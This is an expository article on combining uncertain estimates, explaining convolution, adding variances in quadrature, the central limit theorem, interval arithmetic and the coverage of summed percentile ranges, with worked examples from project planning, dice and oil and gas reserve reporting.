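# Combining uncertainty estimates: convolution, interval arithmetic and compounded error

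## Ranges, quartiles and the problem of combining them

People often calculate a number from other numbers that they know only roughly. For example, a planner adds up the likely lengths of a project's stages, or a physicist works out the power of a resistor from a voltage, a resistance and a temperature. Combining uncertainty estimates means working out how uncertain the result is from what one knows about the inputs.

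A planner wants to give a range for the length of a project with two stages, where the second stage starts when the first one ends. For each stage, the planner's median estimate is 10 months and the interquartile range is 8 to 12 months. This means the planner thinks each stage has a 50% chance of taking between 8 and 12 months, a 25% chance of taking less and a 25% chance of taking more.

Adding the lower ends of two stages' ranges, and then the upper ends, may or may not give the right combined range, depending on what the ranges mean and on whether a delay in one stage makes a delay in the other more likely.

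### What the quartiles leave out

A probability distribution lists every value a quantity might have, with a probability for each value or group of values. The planner can base it on records, such as data on two hundred similar stages, or on judgement if only experience is available. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2008), the reference guidance from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, accepts both sources and treats either kind of distribution as a model of what somebody knows.

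Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a stage will take 7, 9, 11 or 13 months, with a probability of 25% for each. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, here 10 months, midway between 9 and 11. The lower quartile has 25% of the probability below it, which puts it at 8, and the upper quartile has 75% below it, which puts it at 12. The interquartile range (IQR) runs from one quartile to the other and holds the middle half of the probability. (Some writers keep the name for the width of that range, here 4 months.)

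The variance is another measure of spread, defined as the average squared distance from the mean. The mean of these four values is 10 months. Their distances from it are 3, 1, 1 and 3 months, so the squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.2 months.

If the stage's worst case is 25 months instead of 13, the median is still 10 and the quartiles are still 8 and 12, because a quarter of the probability still lies above 12. But the mean rises to 13 months, the variance to 50 and the standard deviation to 7.1 months. The summary "median 10, interquartile range 8 to 12" fits both versions of the stage, though the second could take more than two years.

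Converting quartiles to a standard deviation requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The common assumption is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. For a range with a "fifty-fifty chance" of containing the value, JCGM recommends taking the midpoint as the best estimate and 1.48 times the half-width as the standard deviation, provided that the distribution is roughly normal. In the guide's example, a machinist gives even odds that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. The half-width is 0.04 mm, so the standard deviation is about 0.06 mm. The same rule gives each stage of the project a standard deviation of about 3.0 months, which is reasonable if the stage's duration is roughly normal but less than half the true value if the 25-month case is real. Some distributions have no variance, as JCGM (2008) points out in the guide's supplement on simulation methods,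 but one can still state a range that contains the value with a given probability.

The standard deviation is worth this trouble because variances, unlike percentile ranges, add under convolution, the operation that gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. *Asymmetric Errors* (Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev, 2025), a study of lopsided uncertainties in particle physics, makes this point about ranges that hold 68% of the probability. It also applies to ranges that hold 50%.

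Two errors are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. If the lengths of the two stages are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the chance that both run past 12 months is a quarter of a quarter, about 6%, and the chance that both stay between 8 and 12 is only 25%. (The total can still be unremarkable when one stage is long and the other short.) If one unreliable contractor does the work in both stages, the chance that both run late could be as high as 25%, even though the quartiles of each stage are the same. The planner's question therefore has no single answer without assumptions about the shape of the two distributions and how the stages depend on each other.

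### Hard limits and percentile ranges

A range such as "8 to 12 months" can give either hard limits, which the quantity cannot go beyond, or percentiles, in which case the quantity has a known probability of falling outside the range.

Some ranges do have hard limits. If a digital scale rounds correctly and shows 12.64, the reading before rounding was between 12.635 and 12.645. A proportion cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. The guide gives the example of a handbook that lists a coefficient for the thermal expansion of copper and says only that the error "should not exceed" a certain amount. When only the limits are known, JCGM suggests treating every value between them as equally probable, which makes the standard deviation half the distance between them divided by √3.

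The coverage of a percentile range is the probability that it contains the true value. The IQR has a coverage of 50%, but so does the range "anything up to 10 months" for each stage of the project. As JCGM notes, there is generally more than one range for any stated probability, so a full description includes how the range was chosen. The IQR is chosen to leave a 25% probability on each side.

The difference matters a lot once the range is used in a calculation. The table shows the guide's conversion rules applied to a single range for one stage of the project.

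| What "8 to 12 months" means | Assumed shape | Standard deviation (months) | Chance of more than 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% range (the IQR) | normal | 3.0 | 25% |
| range with about a two-in-three chance | normal | 2.0 | 16% |
| 90% range | normal | 1.2 | 5% |
| 99% range | normal | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| hard limits | all values equally probable | 1.2 | 0 |

Mistaking an interquartile range for hard limits understates the standard deviation by a factor of about two and a half before any estimates are combined.

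Readers do make something like this mistake, even when they can see the percentage. In *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 248 people in the United States judged two geologists' forecasts of how far a flood would reach. Geologist A gave a 50% probability to a distance of 4 to 7 km, and geologist B gave a 90% probability to 2 to 9 km. Participants then learned the outcome, which was 2, 3, 8 or 9 km depending on their group, always outside A's range and within B's. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), A's forecast averaged 3.17 and B's averaged 6.06.

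Yet the two geologists could hold the same view of the flood. A normal distribution with quartiles at 4 and 7 km has a 90% range of about 1.8 to 9.2 km, which is B's forecast with slightly different rounding. A forecaster whose 50% ranges are well judged will miss half the time, so one miss is very little evidence against A. In a further experiment with 170 Norwegian psychology students, including a percentage with the forecasts made no detectable difference to the ratings. Teigen and colleagues do not call the ratings mistaken, since there is no agreed way to score a single forecast. That seems fair for ratings, but overlooking the percentages is more worrying if the same people then calculate with the ranges.

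People can also misjudge how probability is distributed inside a range. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) told students, for example, that a town had an average annual rainfall of 30 inches and a 95% chance each year of being within 12 inches of that average. The students then estimated the chance of rainfall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. Under a normal distribution, the answers are about 38%, 68% and 86%. Spreading the 95% evenly over the range would put only 24% within 3 inches. Students more often assumed a flat distribution like this, or a bell curve that was too broad, when given wide ranges with high coverage than when given narrower ranges with moderate coverage. Students with better number skills made more accurate estimates overall but were also more prone to assume a flat distribution. The narrowest range in the experiment had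 60% coverage, so the results are only suggestive for the IQR, which covers 50%.

Stated coverage can also be wrong. Teigen and colleagues cite forecasters whose 80% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. If those errors were normal and centred on the forecasts, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80% coverage. Every method of combining uncertainties starts from the input ranges, and none can correct ranges that are too narrow.

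Adding the ends of the two ranges is a simple case of interval arithmetic, which finds the lowest and highest results that the values in the ranges allow. With hard limits, the sum is also a hard limit. If neither stage can take more than 12 months, the project cannot take more than 24 months. Quartiles give no such guarantee, because each stage has a 25% chance of running past its upper quartile. The probability that the project will take longer than the sum of the two upper quartiles still has to be worked out.

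### Combining errors and pooling estimates

"Combining" can mean two tasks with opposite effects. Barlow and colleagues call them "combination of errors" and "combination of results", and suspect that people confuse them because both are called error analysis.

Combination of errors occurs when several different quantities enter one calculation. One example is finding the length of a rod by measuring the positions of its two ends and subtracting. Suppose the ends are at −2.5 and 2.5, so the length is 5.0, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.0. The variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the length is √2, or about 1.4, which makes the length less certain than the position of either end.

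Pooling, or combination of results, merges several estimates of the same quantity into one, which becomes more precise as data are added. Suppose somebody takes two independent readings of one end of the rod, each with a standard deviation of 1.0, and averages them. The sum of the readings again has a variance of 2. The average is half the sum, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the average has a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. With ten such readings, the standard deviation would be about 0.3.

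The best weights for averaging estimates of unequal quality are proportional to one over each estimate's variance. Barlow and colleagues show that this rule also holds for non-normal errors, as long as one averages the means of the distributions and not their medians. Two readings with standard deviations of 1 and 2, for example, get weights of 80% and 20%, and the pooled value has a standard deviation of about 0.9, slightly lower than that of the better reading alone.

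The two tasks can start from identical figures. Suppose two managers both estimate the length of the first stage, and each gives a median of 10 months and an IQR of 8 to 12, as in the two-stage example. If their errors are independent, pooling their estimates should give a range around 10 months that is narrower than either manager's own. Combining the same figures for two successive stages should give a wider range around a longer time.

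Pooling can make a range too narrow. If both managers took their figures from the same draft schedule, the second opinion adds almost no information, and the narrower range is unjustified. The weighting formula also gives a narrow range when the estimates contradict each other. If one manager expects 10 months and the other 30, each with a standard deviation of 3 months, the pooled estimate is 20 months with a standard deviation of 2.1 months, which neither manager would believe. Barlow and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether results are compatible whenever they are pooled.

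The two-stage project is a case of combining errors because its total length is a different quantity from the length of either stage. From here on, "combining" has only this meaning.

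## Adding independent errors by convolution

Convolution gives the probability of each possible sum of independent quantities. Rolling two dice is a simple example, because each die has six equally likely faces and neither affects the other.

Two dice can total 4 in three ways: 1 then 3, 2 then 2, or 3 then 1. The dice are independent, so each way has a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Only one of the three can happen on a given throw, so the chance of a 4 is their sum, 3/36, or about 8%. The same steps work for every other total. There is one way to throw 2, two ways to throw 3, and so on up to six ways to throw 7, after which the number falls again to one way to throw 12.

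A third die needs no new method. As in the textbook chapter *Sums of Independent Random Variables*, one convolves the distribution of the two-dice total with that of the new die. A total of 4 on three dice comes from 3 then 1 or from 2 then 2, so its probability is 2/36 × 1/6 + 1/36 × 1/6 = 3/216. For any two independent quantities X and Y with whole-number values, the rule is

P(X + Y = z) = sum over all k of P(X = k) × P(Y = z − k)

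where k runs through the possible values of X.

For the two-stage project, suppose again that each stage takes 7, 9, 11 or 13 months with a probability of 25% each. There are 16 equally likely combinations. One of them gives a total of 14 months, two give 16, three give 18, four give 20, three give 22, two give 24 and one gives 26.

Extreme totals are rare because several inputs have to be extreme at once, while many combinations give a total near the middle. One die shows a six one time in six, but ten dice all show sixes only about once in 60 million throws. The total of ten dice can range from 10 to 60, but just under half of all throws land between 32 and 38.

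Adding errors by convolution relies on their being independent. *Sums of Independent Random Variables* includes a simplified version of scoring in bridge, in which an ace counts 4 points, a king 3, a queen 2, a jack 1 and every other card 0. Convolving the distribution for one card 13 times gives a 28% chance that a hand is worth 13 points or more. The calculation treats every card as a fresh draw from a full pack, but in a real deal each high card leaves fewer for the rest of the hand. This lowers the standard deviation of the score from 4.7 points to 4.1, and the chance of 13 or more to about 27%. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, covers the opposite case, in which costs tend to be high together and a very high total becomes more likely.

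### Quantities that vary continuously

A length of time can take any value in a range, so the probability of any one exact value is zero. A probability density solves this problem. It is a curve, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them. If two independent quantities have densities f and g, the density h of their sum is

h(z) = ∫ f(x) g(z − x) dx

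If the first quantity is x, the second must be z − x for the total to be z. The integral adds up the product of the densities at these two values over every possible x. The calculation is the same as for the dice, except that there are now infinitely many ways to reach each total.

Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, explain the formula differently. They model how people choose cars under climate policies, and need to add car prices, fuel costs and other costs that vary between vehicles. If the second of two quantities had a single known value, adding it would shift the first quantity's probability curve along the axis without changing its shape. If the second quantity is uncertain, one shifts the curve by each of its possible values and averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable values. The total's curve is therefore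 a smeared version of the first quantity's curve.

Suppose each stage of the project is equally likely to take any time from 6 to 14 months, which again puts the quartiles at 8 and 12. The density of each stage is 1/8 per month. For a total of 20 months, the first stage can take any time from 6 to 14 months, since the second can always make up the difference. The integral covers 8 months and equals 8 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/8. For a total of 14 months, the first stage must take between 6 and 8 months, since the second takes at least 6. The integral then covers 2 months and equals 1/32. Convolving these two flat densities thus gives a triangular one, which peaks at 20 months and reaches zero at 12 and 28.

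Convolution can also change which values are likely. In another example from *Sums of Independent Random Variables*, two waiting times each have an exponential density, which is highest at zero and declines steadily. The density of their total starts at zero, because a total of zero would require both waits to be zero, and peaks at the average length of one wait. Many other convolution integrals have no neat solution, so a computer evaluates them numerically.

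### Means and variances add

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The textbook chapter *Limit Theorems* proves this for any two quantities, independent or not.

For variances, independence matters. Let a be the distance of the first quantity from its mean, and b the distance of the second from its own, counting values below the mean as negative. The total is then a + b away from its mean. Its squared distance is

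(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

and the variance of the total is the average of this expression. The average of a² is the variance of the first quantity and the average of b² is the variance of the second. If the two are independent, then b averages zero whatever the value of a, so the product ab also averages zero and the middle term disappears. The variance of the total is the sum of the two variances.

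Taking square roots gives the rule for standard deviations, known as adding in quadrature:

standard deviation of the total = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the inputs. With more inputs, the expansion contains one product like ab for each pair, so the rule holds whenever every pair is independent. It also holds for differences. If one subtracts the second quantity, the middle term becomes −2ab, which still averages zero. This is why the two measurement errors in the rod example add up even though the length is a difference.

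The 16 combinations for the two-stage project confirm that the variances add. Each stage has a variance of 5. The totals lie 6, 4, 2 or 0 months from their mean of 20, and their squared distances average 160/16 = 10. If the worst case for each stage is 25 months instead of 13, each stage has a variance of 50 and the total has a variance of 100, so the standard deviation of the total is 10 months.

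The derivation requires finite variances, which some heavy-tailed errors lack, but it makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. Mercure and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that adding in quadrature requires normal distributions. Normality is needed to turn the standard deviation of the total into a range with a known coverage. They also suggest, as a first intuition, that the width of the total is roughly the sum of the widths. For two independent errors with equal standard deviations, the total's standard deviation is 1.41 times that of each, so the sum overstates it by about 40%.

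### Quartiles generally do not add

The table gives four versions of the two-stage project. In all of them, each stage has a median of 10 months and quartiles of 8 and 12, and the stages are independent.

| Length of each stage | Standard deviation of the total (months) | IQR of the total (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 9, 11 or 13 months, 25% each | 3.2 | 18 to 22 |
| any time from 6 to 14 months, equally probable | 3.3 | 17.7 to 22.3 |
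| normal | 4.2 | 17.2 to 22.8 |
| 7, 9, 11 or 25 months, 25% each | 10.0 | 18 to 34 |

Adding the quartiles would give 16 to 24 months, which is too wide for the first three rows. In the last row, 24 months is too low for the upper quartile, which is 34 months because 7 of the 16 combinations include at least one 25-month stage. The median in that row is 21 months, so the medians do not add either.

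The second row comes from the triangular density. For z between 12 and 20, the probability that the total is below z months is the area of a small triangle, (z − 12)²/128. Setting this equal to 25% gives a lower quartile of 12 + √32, or about 17.7 months. The density is symmetric about 20, so the upper quartile is about 22.3 months.

Calculating the right-hand column requires more than the quartiles of each stage, because convolution also depends on how far the probability extends beyond them.

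### Normal errors

For normal errors, a simple rule does exist, because the sum of two independent normal quantities is itself normal. *Sums of Independent Random Variables* proves this for two quantities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the convolution integral contains the product of e^(−(z − y)²/2) and e^(−y²/2). Adding the exponents and rearranging gives

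(z − y)²/2 + y²/2 = z²/4 + (y − z/2)²

The first term on the right does not contain y, so it can move outside the integral. The remaining integrand is a bell curve centred on z/2, and the area under it is the same for every z. The density of the sum is therefore proportional to e^(−z²/4), which is a normal curve with a variance of 2. The general case works the same way, with longer algebra.

The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.6745 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the IQR is 1.349 standard deviations wide. (The factor of 1.48 for converting half the IQR to a standard deviation is 1 divided by 0.6745.) Because the total is also normal, the same 1.349 applies to it. If the IQRs of the inputs have widths W₁ and W₂, the width of the total's IQR is

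1.349 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²) = √(W₁² + W₂²)

so the widths of normal IQRs add in quadrature, just as standard deviations do.

If the durations of the project's two stages are normal and independent, their medians equal their means, so the medians add to give a median total of 20 months. Each IQR is 4 months wide, so the IQR of the total is √(16 + 16) ≈ 5.7 months wide, running from about 17.2 to 22.8 months. The standard deviation of the total is 4.2 months. The chance that the project takes longer than 24 months, the sum of the two upper quartiles, is therefore about 17%, compared with a 25% chance that each stage exceeds its own upper quartile.

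As stages are added, the uncertainty in the total grows in months but shrinks as a percentage of the total. Sixteen such stages would have a median total of 160 months. The IQR is √16 = 4 times as wide as for one stage, so it runs from 152 to 168 months. That is 5% either side of the median, compared with 20% for a single stage. This improvement depends on the errors being independent.

### The central limit theorem

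Few real errors are exactly normal, but sums of many independent errors often come close. According to the central limit theorem, the distribution of a sum of independent quantities approaches a normal distribution as their number grows, provided their variances are finite and no single quantity accounts for a sizeable share of the total variance. The mean of that normal distribution is the sum of the individual means, and its variance is the sum of the individual variances.

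Abraham de Moivre proved the first version of the central limit theorem in the eighteenth century, for the number of successes in repeated trials such as coin tosses. Pfaffelhuber (2024), in *The Central Limit Theorem*, gives the exact requirement for inputs with different distributions, known as the Lindeberg condition. For any fixed fraction of the total's standard deviation, however small, the share of the total variance that comes from inputs lying further than that from their means must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. This condition holds if and only if the sum tends to a normal distribution and every input's share of the variance tends to zero.

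The lecture notes *Central Limit Theorems and Proofs* contain a proof of the central limit theorem by the method that Lindeberg published in 1922. The proof replaces the inputs one at a time with normal quantities of the same variance. When each input is small compared with the total, all the replacements together change the distribution of the total very little. Once every input is normal, the total is too. This explains why the final distribution depends on the inputs' variances but not on other details of their shapes.

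The central limit theorem describes a limit, so it does not give the accuracy of the normal approximation for a particular number of inputs. The textbook chapter *Central Limit Theorem* compares approximate and exact answers. The chance of between 40 and 60 heads in 100 coin tosses is 96.42% by the normal approximation and 96.48% exactly. For exactly eight sixes in 36 rolls of a die, the approximation gives 12.0% and the exact answer is 10.9%. The approximation is less accurate for the die because there are fewer trials and because the outcomes are lopsided, with a six having only one chance in six.

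As more errors are added, the middle of the distribution usually becomes normal sooner than the extremes. For example, the sum of three independent errors, each uniformly distributed between the same limits, has a 95% range of 1.94 standard deviations either side of the mean, against 1.96 for a normal distribution. Its 99% range is 2.38 standard deviations either side, against 2.58, so a normal approximation makes very large errors look more likely than they are. When the individual errors have long tails, the approximation makes very large errors look less likely than they are. Barlow and colleagues note that the central limit theorem can help in particle physics, where a result often has many sources of error and several are lopsided.

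In an opinion poll, each respondent contributes a small independent sampling error, so the theorem applies well to sampling. The same textbook chapter reports 10,000 simulated polls of 1,200 people, drawn from a population in which 54% support one candidate, and 9,648 of the polls came within 3 points of the truth. It also lists Gallup's final survey before each of the 16 US presidential elections from 1936 to 1996, typically with samples of around 1,500. Five of these surveys were wrong about the winner's share by more than 3 points, whereas sampling error alone would cause a miss that large in about one poll in fifty. Most of the excess probably came from errors that were not independent and so do not cancel as the sample grows, such as those caused by leaving out one kind of voter or by a late national shift in opinion.

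### The largest error dominates

Adding in quadrature squares the errors before summing them, so large errors count for much more than small ones. Two independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 3 combine to √(100 + 9) ≈ 10.4. The smaller error is almost a third the size of the larger, but it raises the total by only 4% and contributes about 8% of the variance (9 of 109).

Anyone who wants a more precise result should therefore reduce the largest error first. Halving the error of 3 lowers the total from 10.4 to 10.1, and removing it lowers the total to 10. Halving the error of 10 lowers the total to 5.8.

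Small errors can still matter when there are many of them. Ten independent errors of 3 have a combined variance of 90, almost as much as the variance of 100 from the single error of 10, and all eleven combine to √190 = 13.8. Dropping one of the ten would make little difference, but dropping all of them would understate the total by more than a quarter.

A dominant error also largely determines the shape of the total's distribution, which is why the central limit theorem excludes this case. If the error of 10 is equally likely to fall anywhere within hard limits and the error of 3 is normal, the distribution of the total is nearly flat in the middle, with rounded edges. The standard deviation of 10.4 is correct, but the IQR is about 17, whereas the normal rule would give 14.

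## What interval arithmetic calculates and why its ranges are usually too wide

Interval arithmetic is far easier to do than convolution because it needs only the two ends of each input's range, rather than the whole distribution. However, it ignores how likely the values between the ends are.

### The rules and their guarantee

Let [a, b] stand for every value from a to b, including the ends. The rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying two ranges are

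[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

where min and max pick out the smallest and largest of the four products.

In subtraction, the smallest difference is the low end of the first range minus the high end of the second, and the largest is the high end of the first minus the low end of the second. If each stage of the project takes between 8 and 12 months, the first can be anything from 4 months shorter than the second to 4 months longer. Multiplication requires all four products of the ends, because negative numbers reverse the order. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4] the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the range is −4 to 8. When both ranges are positive, only low times low and high times high are needed. *A Lucid Interval* (Hayes, 2003) gives the example of a field 68 to 72 metres long and 49 to 51 metres wide,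 which has an area between 3,332 and 3,672 square metres.

Division follows the same pattern unless the divisor's range contains zero. Dividing the endpoints of [2, 4] by those of [−1, 1] gives a range of −4 to 4, but 2 divided by 0.1 is 20.

Several mathematicians arrived at these rules independently. Rosalind Cicely Young published a version in 1931, but the most influential one came from Ramon Moore, who worked in the research laboratories of the aerospace company Lockheed. *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore* (Hansen, 2001) dates his idea to the spring of 1958. Moore developed it in a 1962 Stanford dissertation and a 1966 book, *Interval Analysis*.

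Moore wanted computers to keep track of their own rounding errors. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so most calculations leave a small error, and a long calculation can magnify it. Moore proposed storing each number as a range, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up so that the exact value is always inside. For example, one third stored to two digits becomes [0.33, 0.34].

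Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, works through a sequence that starts at about 0.632. Each of seven steps multiplies the current value by the step number and subtracts the result from 1. The exact final value is about 0.112, but ordinary arithmetic that starts from the rounded 0.63 ends at 10.8. Interval arithmetic that starts from [0.63, 0.64] ends at [−39.6, 10.8]. That range is useless as an estimate, but it shows that the starting error has grown 5,040-fold (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7). Running the sequence backwards shrinks errors by the same factor, so the crude range [0.11, 0.12] for the last value gives the first to within 0.000002.

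Interval arithmetic guarantees that if every input lies within its range, the exact result lies within the calculated range. This holds for any distribution of the inputs and any dependence between them. For a single addition, subtraction or multiplication of two separate quantities, the calculated range is also the narrowest possible, as Kearfott explains in *Interval Computations*.

The guarantee covers only the calculation. Moore describes a physicist who blamed rounding error for some results that looked wrong. Repeating the calculation with ranges showed that rounding could have changed the results by no more than one in the sixth decimal digit. The fault was in the physicist's mathematical description of the process.

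Hard limits can also be correct but not very useful. If 100 prices are each rounded to the nearest cent and then added up, each rounding error is at most half a cent, so the total is off by at most 50 cents. The error would get close to 50 cents only if nearly all the rounding errors were large and in the same direction. If they are independent and evenly spread between the limits, the total's error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 cents and a 99% chance of being within 7.5 cents of zero.

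### Inputs that appear more than once

Applying the subtraction rule to x − x, with x between 8 and 12, gives −4 to 4 instead of 0. The rule treats the two x's as separate quantities with the same range, so it allows one to be 8 while the other is 12. Moore describes the result as a loss of cancellation, since the error in the first x should cancel the error in the second.

The problem is harder to spot in longer formulas. Suppose that 8 and 12 months are hard limits for both stages of the project, and the planner wants to know what share of the total time the first stage will take. That share is A/(A + B), where A and B are the lengths of the stages. Interval arithmetic gives [8, 12] / [16, 24], or 33% to 75%. But A appears twice, and a share of 75% would require A to be 12 in the top of the fraction and 8 in the bottom. Dividing the top and bottom by A turns the formula into 1/(1 + B/A),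 in which each length appears once. The range is then 40% to 60%, which is exact.

Kearfott's example is x(x − 1) for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0], although the expression never falls below −0.25. Wang (2006), in *Precision Arithmetic*, lists an equivalent form that avoids the problem, (x − ½)² − ¼. This works only if the square is computed as a single operation, which gives [0, ¼]. Multiplying [−½, ½] by itself gives [−¼, ¼], because interval multiplication treats the two factors as if they could differ.

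If rewriting the expression doesn't help, one can cut the input range into pieces, calculate a range for each, and take the lowest and highest values overall. Moore showed that the result approaches the true range as the pieces shrink. For x(x − 1), two pieces give −0.5 to 0 and ten give −0.3 to 0.

Long calculations can use the same number hundreds of times, and the excess width builds up. A well-known case is solving a large set of simultaneous equations by the standard elimination method. In the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster recall that Moore was quick to point out that the bounds for this problem were poor.

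### Adding matching percentiles

Forecasters usually have percentiles, not hard limits. By 1968, Moore was often hearing suggestions for a probabilistic version of interval arithmetic, but he wrote that the great difficulty was establishing what probability the calculated range would have.

In the two-stage example, the summed range of 16 to 24 months is the correct IQR if the stages have perfect positive dependence, meaning that both always fall at the same percentile of their distributions. Whenever the first stage is at its lower quartile, so is the second.

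To see why, let Q₁(u) and Q₂(u) be the lengths of the two stages at percentile u. Under perfect positive dependence, the total is

Q₁(u) + Q₂(u)

with the same u in both terms. As u rises, neither term falls, so the total doesn't fall either. The lowest 25% of totals are therefore the ones with u below 25%, and the lower quartile of the total is Q₁(25%) + Q₂(25%) = 8 + 8 = 16 months. This argument, which appears in *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform of the sum* (2025), works for every other percentile too, and for distributions of any shape and any number of inputs.

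For example, if two stages are each equally likely to take 7, 9, 11 or 13 months, perfect positive dependence means they always take the same time. The total is then 14, 18, 22 or 26 months, with a probability of 25% each.

Perfect positive dependence is also the only kind of dependence that makes every percentile of the inputs add up to the same percentile of their total. Cheung (2010) proved this for inputs with finite means in *Characterizing a comonotonic random vector by the distribution of the sum*. Individual percentiles can still add without perfect dependence, as the medians do for independent normal errors.

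Wang points out that interval arithmetic gives the worst case for each operation, which means a correlation of +1 between the inputs for addition and −1 for subtraction. The range of −4 to 4 months for the difference between the two stages is the correct IQR only if a long first stage always comes with a short second one. If the stages are independent and normal, adding in quadrature gives an IQR of −2.8 to 2.8 months. Applying interval arithmetic to a formula that both adds and subtracts the same two inputs requires contradictory assumptions about their correlation.

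### Coverage of the added range

The added range makes no allowance for independent errors partly cancelling, so it usually contains the total more often than its label suggests.

If the errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ, a 50% range extends 0.6745σ either side of the median. Adding n of these ranges gives a range that extends 0.6745nσ either side, but the standard deviation of the total is only √n × σ. The added range is therefore √n times too wide. It extends 0.6745√n of the total's standard deviations either side of the median, and the normal distribution gives the probability that it contains the total, which is more than 50% when n is greater than 1. The same steps work for 80% and 90% ranges, with 1.28 and 1.64 in place of 0.6745.

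| Number of independent inputs | Coverage of summed 50% ranges | Coverage of summed 80% ranges | Coverage of summed 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 66% | 93% | 98% |
| 3 | 76% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 82% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 96% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

If the stages are normally distributed, the planner's range of 16 to 24 months covers 66% of the probability. The sixteen-stage project has an IQR of 152 to 168 months, but adding the stages' quartiles would give 128 to 192 months, which covers more than 99% of the probability.

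The coverage of the 16-to-24-month range depends on the distribution. It is 75% if each stage is equally likely to take any time from 6 to 14 months, and 88% if each is equally likely to take 7, 9, 11 or 13 months. For some heavy-tailed errors the coverage is below 50%, so the range found by adding the endpoints is too narrow.

We can check this by counting dice rolls. The range 2 to 5 covers four of the six faces of one die, or 67%. Adding that range to itself gives 4 to 10 for two dice. Of the 36 combinations, one totals 2, two total 3, two total 11 and one totals 12, so the range covers the other 30, or 83%. For three dice the range is 6 to 15. Of the 216 combinations, ten total 5 or less and ten total 16 or more, so the range covers 196, or 91%.

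The excess width is smaller when one error dominates, because the others can offset only a little of it. For two independent normal errors with standard deviations of 10 and 3, adding their 50% ranges gives a range with 60% coverage, compared with 66% when the standard deviations are equal.

### Coverage when the dependence is unknown

With hard limits, the planner can add the ranges without knowing how the stages depend on each other. Percentile ranges keep part of this advantage if their coverage is high. The total can fall outside the added range only if at least one input falls outside its own range, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the inputs' separate probabilities of doing so. Two 90% ranges each have a 10% chance of missing, so the added range covers the total at least 80% of the time, whatever the dependence. Ten 99% ranges give an added range that covers at least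 90%.

For two 50% ranges, the chances of missing add up to 100%, so the summed range has no guaranteed chance of containing the total. Suppose each stage has a 50% chance of taking 10 months, a 25% chance of taking 3 and a 25% chance of taking 25. The range of 8 to 12 months still covers 50%, with 25% on either side. If, in every case, exactly one of the two stages takes 10 months, the total is always 13 or 35 months and never falls within the summed range of 16 to 24. This dependence is worse for the planner's range than perfect positive dependence.

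To guarantee at least 50% coverage for the total of two stages, a planner can add their 75% ranges. For a normal stage with quartiles at 8 and 12 months, the 75% range is 6.6 to 13.4 months, and two of these add up to 13.2 to 26.8 months. If the stages are independent, that range covers about 90%, so it is much wider than a 50% range needs to be.

### Totals for oil and gas

The oil and gas industry routinely adds percentiles, even though its own experts know that the totals are usually wrong. It numbers percentiles in the reverse of the ordinary order. A field's P90 is the amount it has a 90% chance of matching or exceeding, so P90 is the low estimate and P10 is the high one. The range between them has an 80% chance of containing the true amount.

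The US Geological Survey (USGS) report *Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources in the Lower Indus Basin* (2017), which covers part of Pakistan, gives low estimates that have a 95% chance of being matched or exceeded and high estimates that have a 5% chance. The low estimates are 2,838 billion cubic feet for conventional gas and 3,195 billion for shale gas, and the low estimate for the total is their sum, 6,033 billion. The high estimates of 13,414 and 43,841 billion likewise add up to the high estimate for the total, 57,255 billion. USGS notes under the table that such figures add "under the assumption of perfect positive correlation".

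That is a strong assumption for the shale estimate, which covers three rock units. USGS gives one of them a 50% chance of containing any recoverable gas and another an 80% chance, so both have a low estimate of zero. The sum of the low estimates is the right low total only if both of these units are empty whenever the third is at its low estimate. If the three were independent, the chance of both being empty and the third being at or below its low estimate would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5%. But the units aren't fully independent, since two of them lie in the same Cretaceous shales.

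Oil companies also report reserves, the amounts they expect to recover commercially from known fields. The standard rules for classifying reserves are in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' (SPE) *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2025). Proved reserves correspond to P90, and the "3P" total, which also includes probable and possible reserves, corresponds to P10. SPE accepts statistical methods for adding up the reservoirs within one field, property or project. Above that level, it recommends plain arithmetic sums for reporting, but cautions that the proved total may be "very conservative" and the 3P total "very optimistic".

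The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies report to investors, has a similar rule that reported reserves should be "simple arithmetic sums" of the separate estimates. PetroWiki's *Aggregation of forecasts*, a page in SPE's online reference work, quotes this phrase from the regulation.

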